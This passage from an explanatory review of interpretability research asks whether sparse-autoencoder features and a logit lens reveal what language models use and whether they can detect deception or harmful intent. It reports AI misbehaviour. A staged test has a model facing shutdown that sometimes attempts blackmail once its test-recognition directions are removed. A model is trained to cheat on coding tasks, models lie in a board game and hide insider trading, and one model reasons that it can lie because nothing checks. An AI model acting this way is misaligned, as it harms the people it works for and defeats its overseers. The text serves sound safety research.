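where h is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activity into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for example, is the one that on average makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Researchers can then describe the activity at any token by the words whose directions are strongest.

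Researchers who label an SAE feature from its examples know what activates it but still have to find out what effect it has. The lens labels a direction by its average effect, so they still have to test what the model does with that direction in a particular case.

The team measured how strongly two directions were present, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activity unchanged. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to think of a spider, which the prompt doesn't mention. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, which resemble the one about Kobe Bryant, the predicted new answer ranked first after the swap in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

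The team also swapped the answers to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8". The spider swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then the number.

A swap changes a concept the model is already using, by an amount taken from the model's own activity, whereas steering at 5× or 10× imposes strengths that no text produces. A swap is still an intervention, but it reveals much more about what the model was doing before anyone intervened.

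### Present but unused

Gurnee and colleagues also found an example of what the 0.12 correlation suggests. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, such as one in Spanish, and set it four kinds of task. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four. They then swapped Spanish for French.

| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" |
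| Answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author | Victor Hugo in place of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Still correct |

Across eight passages, answers to the first two tasks nearly always followed the swap, while answers to the other two hardly changed. So whether the model uses a representation depends partly on the task. An ablation showing that Sonnet uses a deception feature to answer a question about a con artist would not show that Sonnet uses the feature when its own answer misleads someone.

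The language experiment has a weakness. The team made the swap only on the tokens of the question, so the model could have relied on the passage itself to continue it. A similar experiment avoids this problem. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 text broken into lines of equal length and asked it to carry on. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the team exchanged every count in the forties for one in the sixties, at every token, the line breaks did not move. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages.

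Here the model clearly used the line length even though the lens showed nothing. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through the directions they can read, and they say a sufficiently practised bad habit might not.

Removing many of these directions at once had a similarly uneven effect. The team removed the ten strongest at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment judgements barely changed. Anthropic describes the resulting model as still interacting normally but having lost its higher-order functions.

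One measurement tested SAE features directly, though on newer models than Claude 3 Sonnet. The team calculated how strongly the next layer's neurons amplify different directions, compared with random ones. In the middle of the network, the neurons amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. They also strongly amplified the SAE features most similar to lens directions, but amplified the least similar half only about as much as random directions. Many of the less similar features concern syntax and bookkeeping, so low amplification may be normal for them. Attention could still carry them to other tokens, and the team describes the measure as approximate because it ignores context. Even so, it suggests that the rest of the network responds much more to some dictionary features than to others, and nobody can tell which from their labels.

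The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few pieces of information available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on that comparison and mention that the paper was still changing while they corresponded with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. The evidence about whether the model uses these features does not depend on whether the comparison holds.

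### A blackmail test

The most safety-relevant ablation in the paper uses a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and later "threatening" and "murder".

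Yet Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the scenario. Anyone who had judged it by those words alone would have expected worse. A model presumably has to recognise an opportunity for blackmail in order to decline it, just as Claude 3 Sonnet's harm feature helps it to refuse.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model may have recognised a test. The researchers removed 28 directions for words of this kind and ran the scenarios again. The share of runs in which the model's output described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) with the directions removed, and in none with them intact. If removing the directions had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the runs without them would be about 1 in 8,000.

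Recognising the test contributed to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but was not the main reason for it, because the model still refrained from blackmail in 93% of ablated runs, mostly on ethical grounds. The main comparison only covers runs with and without the ablation. A third condition, ablating 28 unrelated directions, would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. The list also includes "sham" and "fake", which may relate to dishonesty as well as to tests. The researchers tested the directions for artificiality but not the ones for leverage or threats, so it is unknown whether those directions influenced the blackmail attempts.

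### Internal conflict and honesty in newer models

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. Right after this opening, the word "BUT" was strong in the lens, much stronger than when the answer began with the option the model preferred. Whatever "BUT" represents here, the model still went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases. Claude 3 Sonnet's internal conflict feature could likewise have been active before the false claim about forgetting without affecting that claim.

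The team also studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately taught to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's answer, and almost never did in a normal version of the model. But the signal was already substantial after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any, so some of the signal may reflect what the model had read about. The team detected the words but did not remove them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they contribute to the cheating.

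The evidence for honesty is more direct. The researchers added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" to unfinished runs of Haiku 4.5 on work tasks. They trained the model only on written answers to these questions, and the answers drew on Anthropic's principles for Claude. The model's behaviour then improved in runs where nobody asked such a question. Words such as "honest", "ethical" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during those runs, and removing their directions largely reversed the improvement.

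This is stronger evidence than anything reported for Claude 3 Sonnet that a model's concept of honesty affects its behavior when nobody mentions honesty. But the training was designed to create that link, so the result shows only that such a link is possible and doesn't establish that Claude 3 Sonnet's honesty feature had one. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it has no ready counterpart to a feature like "Biding time". To find out whether that feature contributes to anything, researchers would have to ablate it while a model is actually hiding what it can do.

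## Whether such features detect deception and other misconduct

A developer could use a feature as a warning sign without knowing what the model does with it, if the feature is reliably active when a model or its user is doing something wrong. Templeton and colleagues hoped that features would one day let developers tell whether a model is lying, and detect when it is helping with biological weapons and stop it. They did not measure how well any of their features works as a detector, and left open which features matter during jailbreaks, requests for weapons advice and questions about Claude's goals. They asked how the features of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave deceptively in certain situations, relate to the linear probes that already predict its harmful behaviour. They also asked whether developers can use features to tell that further training has made a model more likely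 to misbehave.

Later studies have partly answered the questions about jailbreaks and weapons advice, mostly on models other than Claude 3 Sonnet. The nearest evidence on goals and values is Gurnee and colleagues' experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had to argue against its own preference, and it used the lens, not SAE features. Researchers have also checked whether features labelled "deception" are active while a model lies, which tests the safety labels more directly than those questions do.

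### Casper's demand for competitive uses

On the day the Sonnet paper appeared, the researcher Stephen Casper responded with *EIS XIII*, a post in his series on interpretability for engineers. He praised the experiments but argued that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs help with any task that would make AI safer. About two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. He judged that the paper had fulfilled three, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, which he credited to the experiments with safety-relevant features. The seven unfulfilled predictions included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as other methods can.

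Casper gave the paper a score of −0.74. Under his rule, a prediction with probability p adds 1 − p if it comes true and subtracts p if it doesn't, so the score is the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of the probabilities. Three predictions came true, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. The paper fell only slightly short of what he expected, and every prediction he had rated above 50% came true. His more serious criticism is about the kind of achievement that was missing.

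One commenter asked whether the steering examples weren't already a practical use. Casper replied that Anthropic had not chosen a list of changes in advance, such as the edits in an earlier model-editing study, and then tried to make them with an SAE. He also said it had not compared its results with fine-tuning, ordinary steering or any other way of changing a model. He accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a great deal of compute before it can be used.

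Casper also wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. Some readers thought this too harsh. One pointed out that it matters whether the method works on large models, and that independent researchers can't run that experiment. Another disputed his suggestion that Anthropic's publicity was behind a policy memo in which the investment firm a16z claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. This reader blamed the firm, since Anthropic's team had said openly how much remained to be done. Casper called the points fair but thought that headline claims about "interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding.

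Nobody can settle the question of motive from the paper, but the demand for competitive tasks is easy to apply to later work. Such tasks could also help show what features represent. If a deception feature kept working on a new kind of lie after a detector fitted to the old kinds had failed, that would be good evidence that the feature tracks deception itself and not the circumstances in which deception usually occurs.

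Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market question, would have resolved to "yes" if the field had achieved eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Eight was a high bar, so the field could still have made progress on several of them, and individual studies are more informative.

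### Prompts about biological weapons

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic set up a test with the fixed task and baseline that Casper had asked for. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. One kind used the activations of SAE features, and the other used the raw activity, the list of numbers that the SAE takes as input. Both kinds computed a weighted sum of their inputs, and a penalty made the first kind rely on relatively few features.

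The researchers ran the test on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the middle layer of each. The Sonnet dictionary had about a million features, but they had trained it on data with extra machine-written biology text. Their results therefore do not show how well the biological weapons features from the May 2024 paper would work as detectors.

On Sonnet, features did best on the machine-written test prompts when the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On a dataset labelled "human", presumably of prompts that people wrote, the raw activity did slightly better. The researchers are not sure why, but they suggest that taking the highest activation gives the classifier about a hundred times more active features per prompt, which may let it overfit to quirks of the machine-written text. The "human" result probably matters more to developers, because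 people write most of the requests a monitor would have to judge.

Features had a clearer advantage on prompts that the team had translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean and Hebrew. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one example, the raw classifier changed its classification of a student's question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in shorthand, while the feature classifier rated both versions harmless.

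This is the best result in favour of features as detectors, and it fits the Sonnet paper's finding that one feature can respond to the same concept in several languages. The result does not show that features generalise better in every respect, because translating a prompt changes its form but not the request. A new way of disguising the request would be a harder test.

Classifiers worked better when the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts treated dialogue markers the same way the model's own training text did. The training text for the May 2024 dictionaries contained no such markers, so those dictionaries would probably work less well for monitoring conversations.

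The researchers also trained a classifier on only the part of the activity that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activity. They did not investigate why, but suggested that shrinkage leaves a little of each feature in the remainder, where a classifier can still detect it. A monitor that reads only features therefore misses a part of the model's activity that contains much of the same information.

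Bricken and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They conclude that features can be competitive but add a lot of complexity, and that raw activations may be preferable where performance matters most. On the two parts of Casper's standard, the study tested features on a fixed task against a real baseline, and they roughly tied with it.

### Harmful intent under jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a harder test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in a 2025 post. They wanted a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt when the user may be trying to get around the model's safety training. A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak succeeded.

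They also expected the task to suit SAEs. A linear probe fitted to the whole activity can pick up many accidental regularities in its training examples. A detector restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer, and so work better on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

The model was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the detectors read its activations at layer 20. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test, which drew on different datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming passage.

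They compared a linear probe with several SAE-based detectors. One used the single best feature. Others combined 2 to 50 features, chosen either for having the largest activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts or by a sparse classifier. Another probe used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activity. The table gives the results as AUROC or in the post's own terms.

| Detector | Known kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
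|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | about 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The same, with an SAE also trained on chats | about 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 features combined | near-perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Best single feature | much worse | worse, though close in some cases after training on chats |

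A detector using about 20 features could match the linear probe on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones, where the team had predicted features would help. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The probe on the reconstruction shows where some of the loss came from. A linear probe multiplies the activity x by a list of weights w, and x is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus an error, so

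w · x = w · x̂ + w · error

A probe that reads only x̂ has no access to the part the SAE does not reconstruct. This hardly mattered on familiar prompts. On new ones, the share of harmful and harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, if the post reports the gap on the same scale as the other scores. Smith and colleagues infer that their SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that the unreconstructed part is informative.

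These results partly answer Templeton and colleagues' question about jailbreaks, at least for Gemma. The model's activations carried clear information about the user's harmful intent even under a jailbreak that was not in the detectors' training data. When such a jailbreak succeeds, the model does not refuse even though its activations contain this information. This meets Harding's information criterion, but it is unclear how the model uses the information. The results do not identify a single feature for harmful intent.

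Smith and colleagues consider several reasons for this. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have one feature for it. The SAEs might also have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. Or the dictionary might represent misleading regularities just as clearly as real signs of harm, so that choosing a few features does not favour the real signs. The team thinks a mixture of these is likely, and is now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

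Whichever explanation is right, the linear probe's single direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and no feature in the dictionary matched it. This is evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and against the completeness of the dictionary. It is also a reason for caution about searching by label, because a researcher who searched the dictionary for "harmful intent" would have found some plausible features but none that separated the prompts as well as the probe.

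The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing parallel negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour, but suspects that the field has invested too much in them.

One objection is that this was a single task, and the team says it is hard to know how much to conclude from one. The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe, because the researchers had first used SAE features to find and remove misleading patterns in the data. The biological weapons result was more favourable to features. Smith and colleagues think the difference may come from the location of the evidence. In their task, the model seems to gather the information at the end of the user's message, whereas signs of a biological weapons request may be spread over the whole prompt, so it helps to look for each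 feature's highest activation. They suspect that a probe able to weigh different tokens would do as well.

Broader evidence supports the pessimistic reading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the gains disappeared once the team had worked hard on a strong baseline. They also say they wanted SAEs to do better, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

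### Features labelled "deception" while a model lies

The deception features in the Sonnet paper raised the hope that developers could tell when the model itself is misleading someone, rather than when a user's text shows harmful intent.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models in *The Secret Agenda*. They needed a situation in which a model reliably lies and its statement is indisputably false, so they adapted the board game *Secret Hitler*. Their prompt contains an invented record of five rounds. The model is the hidden Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. In the sixth round, another player demands to know its party. The game forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces this rule.

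All 38 models tested lied at least once. Most frontier models lied in every game, and Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 games. The rates are rough because the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30. The result is also weak evidence of a tendency to deceive people in ordinary use, because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and bluffing about one's role is the point of such games. This matters less for testing a detector, because the model still states something it has just been told is false to make the other players believe it.

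The researchers then examined the lies with Google's public SAEs for Gemma. They looked at features whose machine-written labels suggest deception:

| Feature label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

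An alarm based on the four most obvious labels would have missed most of the lies. The one exception was a secrecy feature, but it could be active because the game's rules involve secret roles and hidden loyalties, whether or not the model lies. The main text does not report how active this feature was when a player had nothing to hide.

DeLeeuw and colleagues propose two explanations for why the features did not activate. The labels may be inaccurate, or strategic deception may come from computations spread over many features, so that no single one is active. Both are plausible, and the poor match between some of Sonnet's deception labels and their example texts supports the first. A feature for "deception and betrayal" may respond to descriptions of betrayal but miss a player who falsely claims to be a loyal Liberal, because that player talks about trust and openness. Even a correctly labelled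 feature may have low sensitivity, as Anthropic's team found with the brain sciences feature.

Another possible explanation is that the model treats the lie as a legal move in a game and so does not use its concept of deception. However, the same features were inactive on some examples of insider trading from an earlier study, in which a simulated trader concealed that it had acted on inside information. The game explanation does not fit that lie, although the researchers examined only selected examples.

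They also tried to stop the lying by steering. Using a dashboard from the company Goodfire for its SAE on Llama 3.3 70B, they found more than 100 features with labels related to deception and turned them to their lowest and highest settings. In this version of the game, the parties were Snails and Slugs, and the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

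The contrast with bananas makes sense if features mainly control what a model talks about. A model can't discuss bananas without using the concept, but it can lie about its party without mentioning deception. The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already inactive during a lie. Only pushing it below zero could have an effect. The failures with many separate features therefore repeat much of what the activations had already indicated. The experiment also doesn't show whether turning down a group of features together would have worked.

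Reading a model's written reasoning, one of the simplest alternatives to SAE features, worked much better in this game for some models. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often stated their plan to lie there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, reasoned that it could lie because the system had no means of checking. By Casper's standard, any comparison of detectors would have to include this method as a baseline. It would fail on a model that conceals its plans or writes no reasoning, which is when developers would most want a detector that works from internal activity.

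### Detectors trained on examples of misconduct

The second half of the same paper reached a more favourable conclusion by ignoring labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues built 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers into those that made the trade, those that found the trade without making it, and refusals. They then looked for the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the first group and the refusals. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots for both dictionaries they used.

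The paper takes this as a sign that unlabelled features, considered together, can help to assess risk. The four features it lists as most informative suggest a narrower conclusion. They are labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", and would be more active whenever a text involves placing an order, legal or not. To show that the features track misconduct, the researchers would need to compare illegal trades with honest ones.

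The way the features were selected adds to the doubt. Each dictionary had about 65,000 features, so even if none were related to the answers, we would expect about 65 to show a difference that has a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance. The listed features all concern finance or structured data, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. However, the main text reports clusters and heat maps but doesn't report a detector's accuracy on held-out prompts, so readers can't compare the result with a linear probe.

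Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied how choosing features by such contrasts can go wrong, using reasoning rather than deception. They took features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active.

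They also offer a theoretical reason. Reasoning differs from one problem to the next, but the phrases that accompany it recur. An SAE that has to describe activity with few features can do so most efficiently by learning the recurring phrases and ignoring what varies. Lies differ from one another at least as much as arguments do, so features chosen by contrasting lies with honest answers could easily track typical wording, such as assurances of honesty. Inserting such wording into honest text would be a quick test of any proposed deception feature, including those Templeton and colleagues found with positive and negative prompts.

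Two comparisons of methods for detecting deception include proper baselines. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tried SAE probes for deceptive behaviour and found that linear probes did better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with raw activity as inputs on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using several categories of lie from the DolusChat collection. On most test sets, the SAE features did as well as the raw activity or slightly worse.

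The main exception was a setting that the paper calls harm-pressure, where SAE features improved some of the probes, apparently by separating deception from other safety-related signals that overlap with it. This is a point in favour of features, because a deception detector that reacts to any mention of danger would be of little use. However, the improvement was limited to this one setting, and because compute was limited, the researchers used features from only one layer.

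*Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the SAE preserves information about deception but doesn't make it easier to read. This seems at odds with Smith and colleagues' finding that SAEs discard useful information, though they too found almost no loss on familiar prompts. Both results concern probes trained on labelled examples. Such probes can use a model's activity to distinguish lies from honest answers in the datasets tested, but this doesn't establish whether any individual feature should be labelled "deception". When misconduct is rare, a detector with a good average score can still produce mostly false alarms.

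### Finding problems that nobody had specified

Features were more useful for noticing something unexpected. Bricken and colleagues looked at which features their biological weapons classifier relied on, and found one with a strong weight towards "harmless" that responded to a stylistic property of the request unrelated to harm. In their machine-written data, harmless prompts had this property much more often than harmful ones, so the classifier had learned to treat it as evidence that a request was harmless.

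The researchers confirmed this by adding wording that activates the feature to 300 harmful prompts, producing 900 altered prompts. The feature classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. The classifier that used raw activity made the same mistake, though nobody could have found the cause by reading its weights. For comparison, the researchers also looked for weaknesses by examining the individual raw numbers with the largest weights, but the wording this suggested changed few of the results.

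When retrained without the feature, the classifier did worse on several of the machine-written test sets and about the same on the "human" set. This would be expected if the test sets had the same flaw as the training data, so that part of the earlier accuracy came from the style of the prompts. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the feature was useful.

Smith and colleagues made a similar discovery. One of the features that best separated their harmful from their harmless prompts responded to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training their final probes. They doubt they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

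These cases meet Casper's demand for usefulness better than most of the detection results do, but their competitiveness is less clear. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can find the same kinds of flaw. According to Smith and colleagues, that study found them by looking at the texts that most activate an ordinary linear probe. Bricken and colleagues did not include this stronger alternative in their comparison. They used individual numbers from the raw activity, which are hard to interpret for the same reason neurons are.

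Finding flaws in a dataset is also easier than finding misconduct in a model. The researchers could check each suspicion by reading the prompts, and a wrong guess did little harm. They would need evidence from a model's behaviour to check whether it was hiding a goal, and the model might behave well whenever they looked. Smith and colleagues nonetheless list auditing models and exploring unexplained failures among the few encouraging signs for SAEs.

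The best argument for using features in such audits is that finding them doesn't require labelled examples, as training a linear probe does. Smith and colleagues had thousands of prompts already known to be harmful or harmless, and the studies of lying had transcripts in which the model's real role or actions were known. A developer who suspects that a model has learned some unwanted habit, without knowing which, has no such examples, but a dictionary at least provides a list of candidates to investigate. None of these studies used a sleeper agent, which would be a good test of this advantage because its trainers know the hidden behaviour and can check whether someone reading its features would find it.
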